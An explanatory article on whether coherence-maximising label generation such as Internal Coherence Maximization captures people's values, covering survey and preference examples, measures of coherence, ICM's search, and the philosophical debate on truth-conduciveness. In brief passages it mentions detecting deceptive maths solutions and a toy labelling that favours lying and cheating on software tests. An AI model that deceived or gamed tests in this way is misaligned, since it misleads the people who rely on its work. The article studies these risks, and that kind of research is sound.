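# Does coherence among value examples show that they match what people value?

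## Value examples and the argument from coherence

A value example is a concrete case labeled with what a person or group prefers or believes. The case can be a survey question paired with one possible answer, labeled with whether the group would give that answer, or two replies to the same request, labeled with which one the group prefers. Developers of language models use value examples to show a model what to do when a general principle leaves this unclear.

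Developers have mostly got these labels from people. Since 2025, several research teams have instead had a model produce them by searching for the labels that fit together best, a property usually called coherence. It is not obvious how coherence relates to anyone's values, because a set of labels could be perfectly coherent and match no one's values. Philosophers have long argued over a parallel question, whether a coherent set of beliefs is more likely to be true.

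### Two value examples

Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) use examples of both sorts in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*. One starts from a question the polling organisation Pew Research Center asks Americans: are men and women basically similar or basically different in their approach to parenting? Mahbub and colleagues add the claim that most Republicans would answer "basically different", and leave a blank for True or False. The word in the blank is the label. "Republican" is the persona, the group or type of user whose values the examples should express.

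The preference pair concerns a user who asks whether colours help to sell products. One reply opens with some chat about what a good question this is and then turns to psychology. The other announces two important facts and starts on them. Here the persona is a taste in conversation: someone who likes answers direct, concise and with the facts first. The claim is that this person prefers the chatty reply, and the label is again True or False. (Most readers would probably lean towards False.)

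Both labels are claims about people, so someone could in principle check them by asking those people. Other value examples look more like moral verdicts. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei) uses items such as the claim that it is polite to quit a job with no notice, which comes from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements. The Norm Bank's makers released it as a description of what the participants thought, not as a standard of what is right, so even a label on a bare moral claim may only report an opinion.

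### Why principles need examples

OpenAI publishes a long document, the Model Spec, on how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the document contains worked cases as well as rules. A value such as "be honest" doesn't settle every decision, because honesty can conflict with other values such as warmth, as it does with white lies. So the company adds short prompts, each with a good and a bad reply, usually close to the line between the two. In one, a user wants help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The good reply helps with the plan, while the bad one first raises the ethics of starting such a company. A reader who knew only that the model should assume good intentions might have expected either reply. OpenAI compares the combination of rules and cases to a constitution with case law.

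The company writes only a few examples, all for one set of rules. Groups that disagree need separate examples, so the number grows quickly. In one of their tests, Mahbub and colleagues use 180 survey questions for each of 13 countries, which makes 2,340 labels. A developer who wanted finer groups or new topics would have to ask the people concerned each time. A method that could fill in the labels without asking them is therefore appealing.

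### Base models, prompts and gold labels

The model that fills in the labels is normally a base model, trained only to predict text. Chat models are trained further on human feedback, and there is some evidence that this flattens differences between groups. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models with the survey answers of 60 American demographic groups. The feedback-trained models had moved towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people, and one of them gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Those models are old now, but the worry still explains why Mahbub and colleagues use a base model to choose the labels and a chat model only afterwards, to use them.

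The chat model's prompt contains a description of the persona, then the examples, which are cases with labels, and then a new question. The model uses the description and examples to answer the question, but the model itself does not change. Researchers call this in-context learning. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes such a prompt as a small learning system, in which the examples are the training data and the output is the probability of each possible answer given those examples. This description holds only approximately, because the order of the examples can affect the output in a real prompt, and ideally it would not.

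To check whether a label or an answer is right, an experimenter needs a gold label, which the experiment treats as correct. For survey items, Mahbub and colleagues use the most common answer within the persona. This is a natural choice, but it discards the distribution of the other answers. The American survey items come from OpinionQA, which Santurkar and colleagues built from 1,498 Pew questions. They kept the full distribution of answers for every group, wrote that subjective questions have no "correct" responses, and asked developers not to optimise for the dataset indiscriminately.

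Pew Research Center's *How Americans See Men and Masculinity* (2024) illustrates how a majority label can hide disagreement. Among Republicans and those who lean Republican, 89% say that men and women are basically different in their physical abilities, while 53% say so about what they are good at in the workplace. Both items get the same label under the majority rule, even though nearly half of the group disagrees with the second.

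Gold labels for preference pairs are further removed from the people they describe. Mahbub and colleagues took theirs from *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025), which started from older datasets in which users had rated one of two responses as better. For each response, including the lower-rated one, a language model then invented a short description of someone who would prefer it. Another model checked whether the person described would pick the intended response, and 91% of the descriptions from the best describing model passed. Three doctoral students agreed with the checking model 90% of the time. Mahbub and colleagues then sorted the descriptions into four types by keyword. No one at any stage asked people who like concise answers about the two replies on colour.

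### Filtering and generating

A developer can use coherence on a set of examples in two different ways. In filtering, people supply the examples and the developer drops those that don't fit with the rest. In generating, a model supplies the labels and the developer keeps the set of labels that fit together best.

Mild filtering of value examples is routine. Several people judged each scenario in ETHICS, a benchmark of moral scenarios that Alizadeh and colleagues also use, and scenarios that fell short of a threshold, such as four votes out of five, were discarded as ambiguous. This filter uses agreement between people about a single case. A filter can also use coherence, which here means a relation between different cases.

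In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs and kept 26 million to train reward models, which score a response by how much people would like it. Human annotators first verified a smaller set. For the remaining tens of millions, the team kept a pair without further checks if their best reward model so far agreed with its label. Language models judged the rest after seeing similar pairs that humans had verified. A pair was therefore more likely to be kept if it fitted what a model had learned from other pairs. In one experimental version, the team also swapped the labels on discarded pairs and returned them to the training data.

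This is not a pure case, because Liu and colleagues had moved all the pairs with human labels into the earlier stage, so the automatic filter worked on labels that human annotators had not supplied. Swapping a label also means generating a new one.

The best-known method of generating value examples is Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which Wen, Ankner and colleagues introduced in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025). It starts with unlabelled cases and gives random labels to a few of them, typically eight. It then picks a case, gives it the label that the base model finds most likely given all the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It usually keeps the change only if the whole set then scores better on a combination of mutual predictability and logical consistency. It repeats this many times and can revise its earlier choices. It uses no human answers, but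 people still choose the cases and describe the task. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a short account of the same work, Wen and colleagues state that the algorithm does not remove the need for such human input.

Generating labels relies on coherence much more than filtering them does. If people supplied the examples, every label that survives a filter is still an answer somebody gave, and the risk depends on whose answers the filter removed. A generated label may be one that nobody gave, and it is connected to the group only through the text the base model learned from.

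### Correct, useful, endorsed

Suppose a search has produced a very coherent set of labels for the Republican persona. Someone who calls it a good set could mean any of three things.

The claim that value examples match what people value could mean that their labels are correct, which in an experiment means that they match the gold labels. This is clear enough for the parenting item, which concerns what most Republicans would answer. It is less clear what there is to match when the item is a bare value judgement. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) mixed political value statements with mathematics problems and counted a method as successful if it gave the political statements middling scores, because those statements may have no well-defined answer.

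They could mean that the examples steer a model well, so that it predicts the persona's answers to new questions better with them in its prompt. Examples can do this without all being correct, since a set with some wrong labels may still make the general pattern plain. Even a fully correct set may not be enough for the model to infer what the examples have in common. Mahbub and colleagues report that ICM's labels steer about as well as gold labels, though they are individually less accurate.

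Or they could mean that the people concerned would endorse the labels, that is, accept the judgements as their own, at once or after some thought. An accuracy score doesn't measure whether they would. A Republican who thinks that mothers and fathers approach parenting in much the same way can agree that the label on the survey item is correct and still reject the value it ascribes to the group. Someone else may give the majority answer on the telephone and take it back after five minutes' thought.

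Most experiments measure correctness or steering, because a computer can score both. But when people talk about aligning a system with human values, they usually care about endorsement.

### The argument in four steps

Nobody in this literature sets the case for coherence out as a formal argument, but one can be put together from what Wen and colleagues and Mahbub and colleagues write about why the method should work:

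1. A group's positions constrain one another.
2. A model trained on human text has learned these constraints.
3. The best-fitting labels are the ones that these constraints pick out.
4. So the best-fitting labels reflect the group's values.

Premise 1 is a claim about people. Mahbub and colleagues write that a persona that "holds position X on issue A" is thereby limited in its likely position on a related issue B. Pew's figures loosely fit this claim. Republicans are more likely than Democrats to say "basically different" about physical abilities, hobbies and skills at work, by 14 points or more each time, so you can partly predict a group's answer to one question from its answer to another. The section on inconsistent values in people and in groups tests how consistent the positions of a real person or group are.

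Premise 2 is about models. Wen and colleagues hold that base models have already learned concepts such as truthfulness and helpfulness, so these only need to be drawn out. Mahbub and colleagues hypothesize that the same is true of the distinct values of different populations. They also warn that patterns in text are a proxy for what people value, and a worse one for regions with little presence on the internet. Qiu and colleagues offer a theory of why coherence might carry information from pretraining, which the section on coherence as fit with a pretrained model examines.

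Premise 3 connects the other two. Wen and colleagues give a toy example with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of that. Labelling each claim True or False gives sixteen combinations. Logical consistency requires opposite labels within each pair, which leaves four. One favours honesty and correct code, one favours lying and cheating, and two are mixed. Consistency alone can't decide among these. The set that favours honesty and correct code is chosen because the base model's notion of harmlessness makes it the most likely.

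So premise 3 holds only if the pattern the model finds most readily is the one the group's values follow. Canavan and colleagues found that most of the unsupervised methods they tried settled on whatever feature was most salient to the model, even when the prompt specified a different one. Much of what follows bears on this premise. The section on ways to measure coherence defines "best-fitting", the two after it cover when fit favours truth at all, and the section on coherent examples that follow the wrong concept covers failures.

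The steering experiments test the premises together, so a good score does not show which of them holds. The word "reflect" in step 4 is also ambiguous. The premises might be enough if it means only that the labels are correct, but if it means that the group would endorse the labels, the argument needs a further step, from the positions that a group's texts display to the judgements that its members would stand by. That step would most likely come from reflective equilibrium, the process of adjusting principles and particular judgements to each other until they agree. The section on coherence reached through reflection discusses it.

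## Ways to measure coherence

An algorithm that searches for the labels that fit together best needs a numerical measure of fit. Philosophers and machine-learning researchers have proposed several, and two reasonable measures can rank the same sets of labels in opposite orders. *Why Coherence Matters*, a preprint in formal epistemology (the study of belief with mathematical tools), cites eight works that propose probabilistic measures of coherence and notes that these measures "may differ fundamentally in their assessment".

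A hypothetical survey with two yes/no questions illustrates the disagreement. Ninety per cent of respondents give the majority answer to both questions, 5% give the minority answer to both, and 2.5% give each of the two mixed combinations, so 92.5% give the majority answer to each question. A developer who wants one label per question can choose from four labellings. The percentages could also be the probabilities that a base model gives to each combination, as they are in ICM.

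### Logical consistency

A set of labels is logically consistent if all of them could be correct at once. This is a weak requirement. All four labellings of the survey meet it, because a person can side with the majority on one question and the minority on the other without contradicting themselves. Consistency can rule out labellings only when the items are logically connected. For example, "reply A is better than reply B" and "reply B is better than reply A" can't both be true.

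ICM scores every pair of items 1 if their labels contradict each other and 0 if they don't, then adds up the scores to get a total, I. This misses contradictions that appear only when three or more items are considered together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* makes this point about another pairwise theory, using three claims about who is taller. One puts Jane above Martha, another puts Martha above Karen, and the last puts Karen above Jane. Any two of these claims can be true together, but not all three. Preference labels can form the same kind of circle, with reply A preferred over B, B over C, and C over A, and the total would still be zero.

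If a model gives probabilities instead of labels, consistency can be a matter of degree. In *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, Hess and Levine (2024) call a list of probabilities coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them. They measure incoherence as the distance from the list to the nearest coherent list. For example, suppose a model gives a probability of 0.8 that most Republicans would answer "basically different" and 0.4 that they would not. These should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.2. The nearest coherent pair is 0.7 and 0.3. On one of the distances they discuss (twice the squared difference, summed over the two claims), the incoherence is 0.04. Any list that obeys the laws of probability scores zero, even if the opinions in it are odd.

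### Overlap and Shogenji's ratio

Most philosophers who write about coherence want it to mean that the members of a set agree with or support one another, not just that they don't contradict one another. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, compares some simple formulas for this using a robbery example. He gives no numbers, but suppose there are ten equally likely suspects. Two witnesses both name Steve. Two others are vaguer. One says that Steve, Martin or David did it, and the other says that Steve, John or James did.

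Olsson concludes that joint probability, the probability that both statements are true, is not a plausible measure of coherence. It is 0.1 for both pairs of witnesses, because the vague statements are both true only if Steve did it. Yet only the witnesses who both name Steve agree completely.

Glass and Olsson proposed a measure of overlap that does register the difference:

P(A and B) / P(A or B)

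This measure is the share of cases in which both statements are true, out of those in which at least one is. The witnesses who name Steve score 1. The vague pair score 0.2, because at least one of their statements would be true if any of five suspects were guilty, and both would be true for only one of those five.

Tomoji Shogenji's ratio, from 1999, compares the joint probability with what chance would produce:

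P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

The denominator is the probability that both statements would be true if they had nothing to do with each other. A ratio of 1 means that they are independent, and a higher ratio means that each makes the other more likely. The two witnesses who name Steve score 0.1 / (0.1 × 0.1), or 10. If both had said "Steve, Martin or David" instead, the overlap would still be 1, but the ratio would fall to 3.3 because it gives more weight to agreement on something specific. Olsson suggested that the two formulas may capture different concepts, with overlap measuring how far statements agree and Shogenji's ratio measuring how striking their agreement is.

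In the survey, the two measures rank the pairs of answers in opposite order. The overlap is 0.95 (0.90 / 0.95) for the two majority answers and 0.5 (0.05 / 0.10) for the two minority answers, while Shogenji's ratio is 1.05 for the majority pair and 8.9 for the minority pair. The majority answers are so common that about 86% of people would give both by chance, and the actual figure of 90% is only slightly higher. Only 7.5% of the group gives each minority answer, but two thirds of the people who give one also give the other. A developer who picked labels by Shogenji's ratio would therefore describe the group by a pair of answers that only 5% of its members give.

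Both formulas extend to longer lists. Overlap becomes the probability that all the statements are true divided by the probability that at least one is. Shogenji's ratio becomes the probability that all are true divided by the product of their individual probabilities. The length of the list then affects both scores. Koscholke and Schippers (2016), in *Against relative overlap measures of coherence*, prove that adding a statement can never raise the simple overlap, because it can't add cases in which all are true or remove cases in which at least one is. Shogenji's ratio can rise as statements are added. If n witnesses make the same claim and its probability is p, they score 1/p^(n−1), which grows without limit as n increases. It would therefore make little sense to use either measure to compare a set of 20 value examples with a set of 200, though one can still compare two ways of labelling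 the same items.

### Joint log-probability

Qiu and colleagues use the word "coherence" for the joint probability that Olsson rejected, or more exactly for its logarithm:

log P(label 1) + log P(label 2 | label 1) + log P(label 3 | labels 1 and 2) + …

The bar means "given". By the ordinary rules of probability, this sum equals the logarithm of the probability of all the labels together, and the order of the items makes no difference. The highest possible value is zero, for labels that were certain from the start. With logarithms to base 2, the majority pair scores −0.15, the minority pair −4.3 and each mixed pair −5.3. Without the minus sign, the score is the number of bits that an ideal code would need to write the labels down, so a coherent set in this sense is one that compresses well. (Qiu and colleagues also prove a theorem about this quantity, which belongs to the section on coherence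 as fit with a pretrained model.)

The most coherent set on this measure need not consist of the most popular labels. In a simplified example from Qiu and colleagues, 30% of people use mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and nobody uses it on only one of them. The other 70% split equally among the four pairs that combine mustard or some other sauce on burgers with ketchup or some other sauce on fries. Mustard is then more popular than mayonnaise on burgers, and ketchup is more popular than mayonnaise on fries, at 35% each. But mayonnaise on both is the most probable pair, because each of the other four accounts for only 17.5% of people.

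Qiu and colleagues ask why joint probability needs another name. They answer that in a prompted or fine-tuned model, the quantity no longer reduces to a familiar one and is hard to maximise directly. Olsson's complaint also has less force when the task is to choose labels for a fixed list of items, since a developer has some reason to want probable labels. The drawback is that "coherent" comes close to meaning "probable according to this model".

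Qiu and colleagues use a different measure when they test whether a small model can distinguish honest mathematical solutions from deceptive ones. They take the joint log-probability of a set of solutions and subtract the log-probability of each solution on its own. The result, pointwise mutual information, is the logarithm of Shogenji's ratio. They subtract the individual log-probabilities because the small model assigned higher probabilities to the deceptive solutions when each was scored alone. The paper therefore uses two measures that would rank the majority and minority pairs in opposite orders.

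### Mutual predictability

ICM scores labels by mutual predictability. The model predicts each label from all the others, not only from those that come earlier in a list:

log P(label 1 | all other labels) + log P(label 2 | all other labels) + …

In the survey, someone who gives the majority answer to one question has a 0.973 probability of giving the majority answer to the other. For minority answers, the probability is 0.667. Adding the base-2 logarithms of the probabilities in both directions, from each question to the other, gives −0.08 for the majority pair and −1.17 for the minority pair.

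| Labels for the two questions | Overlap | Shogenji's ratio | Joint log-probability | Mutual predictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both majority | 0.95 | 1.05 | −0.15 | −0.08 |
| Both minority | 0.50 | 8.89 | −4.32 | −1.17 |
| One of each | 0.03 | 0.36 | −5.32 | −6.79 |

With two items, P(A | B) × P(B | A) equals P(A and B) squared, divided by P(A) × P(B). In logarithms, mutual predictability is therefore the joint log-probability plus the logarithm of Shogenji's ratio. It is higher when the labels are probable together and when they are closely tied to each other. In the survey, the joint probability outweighs the ratio, so the majority pair scores higher.

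In larger sets, support between pairs of items can count for too much. The philosopher C. I. Lewis proposed a forerunner of this measure in 1946. He called a set of statements congruent if each one is more probable given all the rest than it is alone. Olsson rejects this definition using a murder case. In the suspect's town, all students and nobody else like to party, all people in their eighties and nobody else watch birds, and hardly anyone is both a student and in their eighties. The four claims are that the suspect is a student, likes to party, is in their eighties and watches birds. Each claim follows from another in the set, so the set is congruent, even though the first two claims barely fit with the last two.

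Mutual predictability has an extreme form of the same weakness. Each claim has probability 1 given the other three, so every logarithm is zero and the set gets the highest possible score, even though its joint log-probability is very low. Value examples could have the same problem if they include near-paraphrases. The model could then predict each label from the label on its near-paraphrase, and a high score would be little evidence that the labels on one topic fit those on another.

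Qiu and colleagues describe a condition under which roughly the same labels should score highest on mutual predictability and joint log-probability. The set has to contain many items that depend on one another only weakly, so that once the model has been given enough labels, further ones hardly change its predictions. Paraphrases break this condition, because the label of an item's paraphrase still helps predict the item's own label however many other labels the model has been given. Mutual predictability also takes more compute than joint log-probability, which in practice limits ICM to tasks with a few possible answers per item.

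### How ICM searches

With 2,000 True/False items there are 2 to the power of 2,000 possible labellings, far too many to score one by one. ICM looks for a good one by making small changes. It rates each candidate set with the score

U = αP − I

where P now stands for the mutual predictability of the whole set, I is the count of contradictions, and α is a weight that the developer chooses. Wen and colleagues start with α at 50. The search then goes as follows.

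1. ICM gives random labels to a few cases, typically eight, and repairs any contradictions among them.
2. It picks a case at random. The case may already have a label, so the search can return to earlier decisions. Unlabelled cases with a logical connection to a labelled one get a much higher chance, for example 100 times higher.
3. The base model reads the other labelled cases in its prompt, and the picked case gets whichever label the model then finds most probable.
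4. If the new label contradicts an existing one, ICM tries every consistent combination of labels for the two cases and chooses the one with the highest U. It repeats this for further contradictions, up to a limit.
5. ICM compares U before and after. It keeps the change if U has risen, and sometimes even if U has fallen. Then it returns to step 2.

Starting with a small number of labels is a compromise between starting with none and labeling every case. With no starting labels, the context didn't make the task clear enough, and the model did little better than chance. When Wen and colleagues gave every case a random starting label, the search often got stuck with a poor set of labels.

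The order of steps 4 and 5 also matters. Suppose a new, correct label contradicts an earlier, mistaken one. If ICM computed U immediately, the contradiction would count against the new label. Because ICM repairs contradictions first, it can change the old label instead.

Step 5 uses a standard technique called simulated annealing. A search that accepted only improvements would stop at the first set that no single change could improve, even if a much better one existed. So ICM accepts a change that lowers U by d with probability e^(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on. With the settings Wen and colleagues report, a change that lowers U by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the first step and about a 2% chance after a thousand steps.

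With α at 50, five points corresponds to a drop of only 0.1 in mutual predictability. Every term in P is zero or negative, so adding a case lowers P unless its label makes the earlier ones easier to predict. Wen and colleagues found that a large α usually gave better labels but could make the search reject too many of them. When that happened, they reduced α to 20 or 30, based on the search's speed rather than on correct answers. On 128 cases, the search needed an average of two to four steps per case.

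The search isn't guaranteed to end at the highest-scoring set, so Mahbub and colleagues run it from several random starting points and keep the highest-scoring result. They may need the repetition more than Wen and colleagues, who start from a handful of labels instead of a random assignment.

The prompt also has to hold all the labelled cases, which is impossible when each is thousands of words long. For such data, Wen and colleagues split the cases into groups, train a copy of the model on all the groups but one, and use it to relabel that group. The model then predicts each label from most of the others rather than all.

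### Giving every item the same label

Mutual predictability has a trivial solution, which is to give every case the same label. If a prompt contains a hundred cases all labeled True, a language model will continue the pattern and predict True for the next case with great confidence, whatever the case is about. The labels predict one another almost perfectly but contain no information about anyone's values.

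For example, suppose the model gives each of 100 labels a probability of 0.99 when they are all identical, but 0.8 when they are a sensible mixture of True and False. With natural logarithms, P is about −1 for the identical labels and about −22 for the mixture, which is much worse.

The penalty for contradictions might not close this gap. Suppose the 100 cases form 50 mirror-image pairs, each with one claim that reply A is better than reply B and one that B is better than A. If every label is True, all 50 pairs contradict themselves. The formula for I counts each contradiction from both sides, so I is 100. With α at 50, U is about −150 for the uniform labels and about −1,116 for the sensible ones, so the uniform labels still score much higher. This fits Wen and colleagues' observation that maximising U alone left many contradictions in the labels, which is why they added the explicit repair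 in step 4.

The consistency rule matters more for some tasks than for others. Wen and colleagues ran ICM without any consistency rule on Alpaca, where labels mark which of two replies is more helpful and harmless, and the search almost always ended with the same label on every example. This rarely happened on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. They don't explain the difference. One plausible reason is that the model distinguishes true claims from false ones more reliably than it distinguishes better replies from worse ones, so a sensible labelling of TruthfulQA scores high enough to compete with one that labels every example the same.

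The wording of the rule also affects which sets of labels it excludes. For TruthfulQA, the rule is that two different answers to a question cannot both be True. This excludes labeling every answer True but allows labeling every answer False. To exclude both, a rule has to require opposite labels, as it can for mirror-image pairs.

### Reversing every label

Even a rule that requires opposite statements to have opposite labels doesn't distinguish a labelling from its reverse. The four statements in Wen and colleagues' toy example form two opposing pairs, one on lying and honesty and one on cheating and correct code. Swapping every True and False in the labelling that favours honesty and correct code produces one that favours lying and cheating. The new labelling is equally consistent, because the labels in each pair are still opposite. Its pattern is also just as simple, since it inverts harmlessness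 in both pairs.

Philosophers call the general problem the alternative systems objection. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, for every coherent system of beliefs one can conceive of others that are equally coherent but incompatible with it. If coherence were enough to justify a system, it would justify all of these incompatible systems.

ICM breaks ties using the model's prior, which is what its training leads it to expect. Take two statements, that honesty is more harmless than lying and that correct code is more harmless than cheating. If the base model's probabilities happened to match the survey (0.90 that both are True, 0.05 that both are False, and 0.025 for each mixture), the results would be the same as in the table. Joint log-probability, mutual predictability and overlap would favour labelling both statements True, while Shogenji's ratio would favour labelling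 both False, which would mean approving of lying and cheating. If the model instead gave a probability of 0.475 to both True and 0.475 to both False, all four measures would score these two labellings equally.

When all four statements are in the prompt, a perfectly logical model could infer each statement's label from the label of its mirror image. Each label would then have a probability of 1 under any consistent labelling, including the reversed one, so mutual predictability could not distinguish between these labellings. For ICM to favour honesty, the model's prior about harmlessness has to influence its predictions even when another line of the prompt already settles the answer. Joint log-probability avoids this problem because the first label in each pair comes before the label of its mirror image, so the model has to predict that first label from its prior.

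The same goes for a persona. If every label were swapped in a set of two-option survey items labelled for Republicans, the new set would break no rule and might look rather like a Democrat's answers. Only the model's associations with the word "Republican" would count against the swapped set.

Wen and colleagues have some evidence that a prior can be strong enough for a search to recover from wrong labels. In one test on TruthfulQA, they made all the starting labels wrong, and the final accuracy fell only moderately. They attribute this to the search correcting early mistakes. That test used a small model and concerned factual claims, on which training text probably supports one side more clearly than it does on contested values.

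## Why a more coherent set need not be more likely to be true

Philosophers call a measure of coherence truth-conducive if a set of labels that scores higher on it than another set is also more likely to be true, other things being equal. They have argued for about thirty years over whether any measure is truth-conducive, and much of the argument has been about what "likely to be true" and "other things being equal" should mean. The main results are negative, though they rule out less than one might expect.

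### The detective and the twin

The debate began with a short article by Peter Klein and Ted Warfield, *What Price Coherence?* (1994). *On Behalf of the Coherentist* (Merricks 1995) quotes their main example. A detective has good evidence that a Mr Dunnit committed a murder. Dunnit had a motive, and several credible witnesses claim to have seen him do it. But another credible witness claims to have seen him two hundred miles away at the time, so the detective's beliefs don't fit together well. Then she finds good evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin whom the alibi witness mistook for him, and when she adds this to her beliefs, they fit together.

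The larger set is more coherent, but it is also less likely to be true as a whole. A set of beliefs is never more likely to be entirely true than a smaller set it contains, because whenever every belief in the larger set is true, every belief in the smaller set is true too. The belief about the twin might be false, so adding it gives the detective one more way to be wrong. Klein and Warfield concluded that coherence is not truth-conducive.

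This argument counts a set as true only if every member is true. That standard is strict for a large set, and no developer would discard a set of labels just for failing it. If each of Mahbub and colleagues' 2,340 country labels had a 0.99 probability of being correct and the errors were independent, the chance that all were correct would be 16% for one country's 180 labels and about one in 16 billion for the full set.

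Merricks objects to the standard on similar grounds. The surest way to keep a set of beliefs free of falsehood is to believe almost nothing, but people want to have true beliefs as well as avoid false ones. He therefore proposes judging beliefs one at a time. It is more probable that Dunnit did it given the twin than without, and none of the detective's earlier beliefs becomes less probable when she adds the new one.

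### Probability given the reports

Another reply is to keep judging the whole set, but by its probability given that certain people have made the claims in it. The detective knows about these reports as well as the claims themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simpler case. Jane says that Tweety is a bird and Carl says that Tweety can't fly. These claims are in tension until Rick says that Tweety is a penguin. The probability of the first two claims should take Jane's and Carl's reports into account, and the probability of all three should also take Rick's into account. The two probabilities rest on different evidence, so the rule about longer conjunctions doesn't determine which is higher.

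Some invented numbers show how much difference this can make. Suppose Tweety is one of 1,000 animals: 490 birds that fly, 8 penguins, 2 ostriches, and 500 animals that aren't birds and can't fly. Each speaker is ten times as likely to make their claim if it is true as if it is false. Before anyone speaks, the probability that Tweety is a flightless bird is 1%, and the probability of a penguin is 0.8%. After Jane and Carl speak, the probability that both are right is 9%. After Rick also speaks, the probability that all three are right is 44%. The larger set is more coherent and, given the reports, much more probable.

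Olsson (2001), in *Why Coherence is not Truth-conducive*, credits Charles Cross with observing that the relevant probabilities are conditional on someone's holding the beliefs. A year later, Bovens and Olsson gave their own example in which a more coherent extension of a set is more probable than the set itself when the probabilities are conditional in this way. Their example defeats Klein and Warfield's argument, but it doesn't show that more coherent sets are generally more probable.

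Olsson's article contains a case in which a more coherent set is not more likely to be true. On Shogenji's ratio, two trivially true statements score 1, and two equivalent statements, each with a prior probability of one in ten, score 10. The trivial pair is certain whether or not anyone has reported it, so the more coherent pair can't be more probable. One could object that the comparison is unfair because the trivial pair was much more probable to begin with. Later results avoid this objection.

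### Two sets that change places

Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, give coherence favourable conditions. Each claim comes from a different source. All the sources are equally reliable and better than chance, and each source's report depends only on whether its own claim is true. (The section on conditions under which coherence is evidence examines these assumptions.)

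Let p be the probability that a source makes its report if the claim is true, and q the probability that it makes the same report if the claim is false. The ratio x = q/p measures how unreliable the source is. It is 0 for a source that never reports a falsehood and 1 for a source whose reports carry no information.

Now suppose that n sources report n claims, and that exactly i of the claims are false. The probability of getting all n reports is then p^(n−i) × q^i, which equals p^n × x^i. Let a_i be the prior probability that exactly i of the claims are false. Adding up the possibilities gives the overall probability of getting the reports:

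p^n × (a_0 + a_1x + a_2x² + … + a_nx^n)

The possibility that every claim is true contributes p^n × a_0 to this total. Bayes' theorem divides the contribution by the total, and p^n cancels:

P(all true | all reports) = a_0 / (a_0 + a_1x + a_2x² + … + a_nx^n)

Consider two sets of three claims, with these prior probabilities:

| | None false | One false | Two false | Three false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
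| Set A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Set B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Both sets have a probability of 0.2 of being entirely true before anyone reports anything. With fairly good sources, at x = 0.2, the reports change this to:

- A: 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.06 + 0.008 + 0.0024) = 0.740
- B: 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.04 + 0.02 + 0.0008) = 0.767

With poor sources, at x = 0.8, the order reverses:

- A: 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.24 + 0.128 + 0.1536) = 0.277
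- B: 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.16 + 0.32 + 0.0512) = 0.274

At x = 0.5 the two sets tie at 0.457.

The ranking of the two sets reverses because good and poor sources make different mistakes likely. Good sources seldom report one falsehood and hardly ever report two or three together, so the main alternative to "all true" is "one false", which has a higher prior in A. Poor sources could easily have produced two or three false reports. B's large prior for two falsehoods then lowers the probability that B is all true, while much of A's probability is on three falsehoods, which x³ reduces further.

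### Why no ranking works

A measure of coherence that depends only on the probabilities of the claims and their combinations can't change its ranking when x changes, because x describes the sources and not the claims. If it ranks A above B, it is wrong for good sources, and if it ranks B above A, it is wrong for poor ones. A tie is also wrong on Bovens and Hartmann's definition, which requires equally coherent sets to be equally probable.

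The proof uses no other fact about the measure, so it applies to measures that nobody has thought of yet. The ones defined in the previous section split over this example. If the three claims in each set are interchangeable, so that no claim is more probable than another, they give these scores (with logarithms to base 2):

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Shogenji's ratio | 1.97 | 1.60 |
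| Joint log-probability | −2.32 | −2.32 |
| Mutual predictability | −1.75 | −1.25 |

Overlap and Shogenji's ratio score A higher, so they rank the sets wrongly when the sources are good. Mutual predictability, which ICM uses, scores B higher and is wrong when the sources are poor. To predict one label from all the others, a model has to compare the case in which every label is right with the case in which only that label is wrong. Cases with two or more wrong labels don't enter the calculation. Mutual predictability therefore ranks sets of interchangeable claims of the same size by how likely they are to be true when the sources are very reliable.

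Joint log-probability is at the opposite extreme. It ranks sets by a_0 alone, which is what the formula gives when x = 1 and the reports are worthless. A two-claim example from Bovens and Hartmann shows where this goes wrong. One pair of claims has prior probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 that none, one or both are false, and the other pair has 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Before the reports, the first pair is twice as likely as the second to be entirely true. After the reports, it is still more likely to be entirely true if x = 0.5 (0.35 against 0.29), but less likely if x = 0.1 (0.74 against 0.85).

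One could object that those pairs differ in how much one would have expected them to be true, and that a fair comparison would hold a_0 equal. For pairs, this works. With a_0 fixed, the denominator of the formula becomes

a_0 + (1 − a_0)x² + a_1(x − x²)

Since x − x² is positive for every x between 0 and 1, the pair with the lower a_1 is more probable however reliable the sources are. But A and B also have the same a_0, and which of them is more probable depends on how reliable the sources are. With three claims, shifting probability between "one false", "two false" and "three false" can make a set more probable at one level of reliability and less probable at another.

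Bovens and Hartmann prove that four assumptions about coherence cannot all be true: coherence is a property of whole sets of claims, it depends only on the probabilities of the claims, any two sets can be ranked by it, and a more coherent set is more probable, other things being equal. They compare their theorem to Kenneth Arrow's proof that no method of combining individual rankings into a social ranking meets a short list of reasonable conditions.

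At x = 0.8, A leads B by less than half a percentage point. A single exception is enough to refute a universal claim, and the theorem doesn't establish how common or how large the exceptions are.

### Olsson's proof

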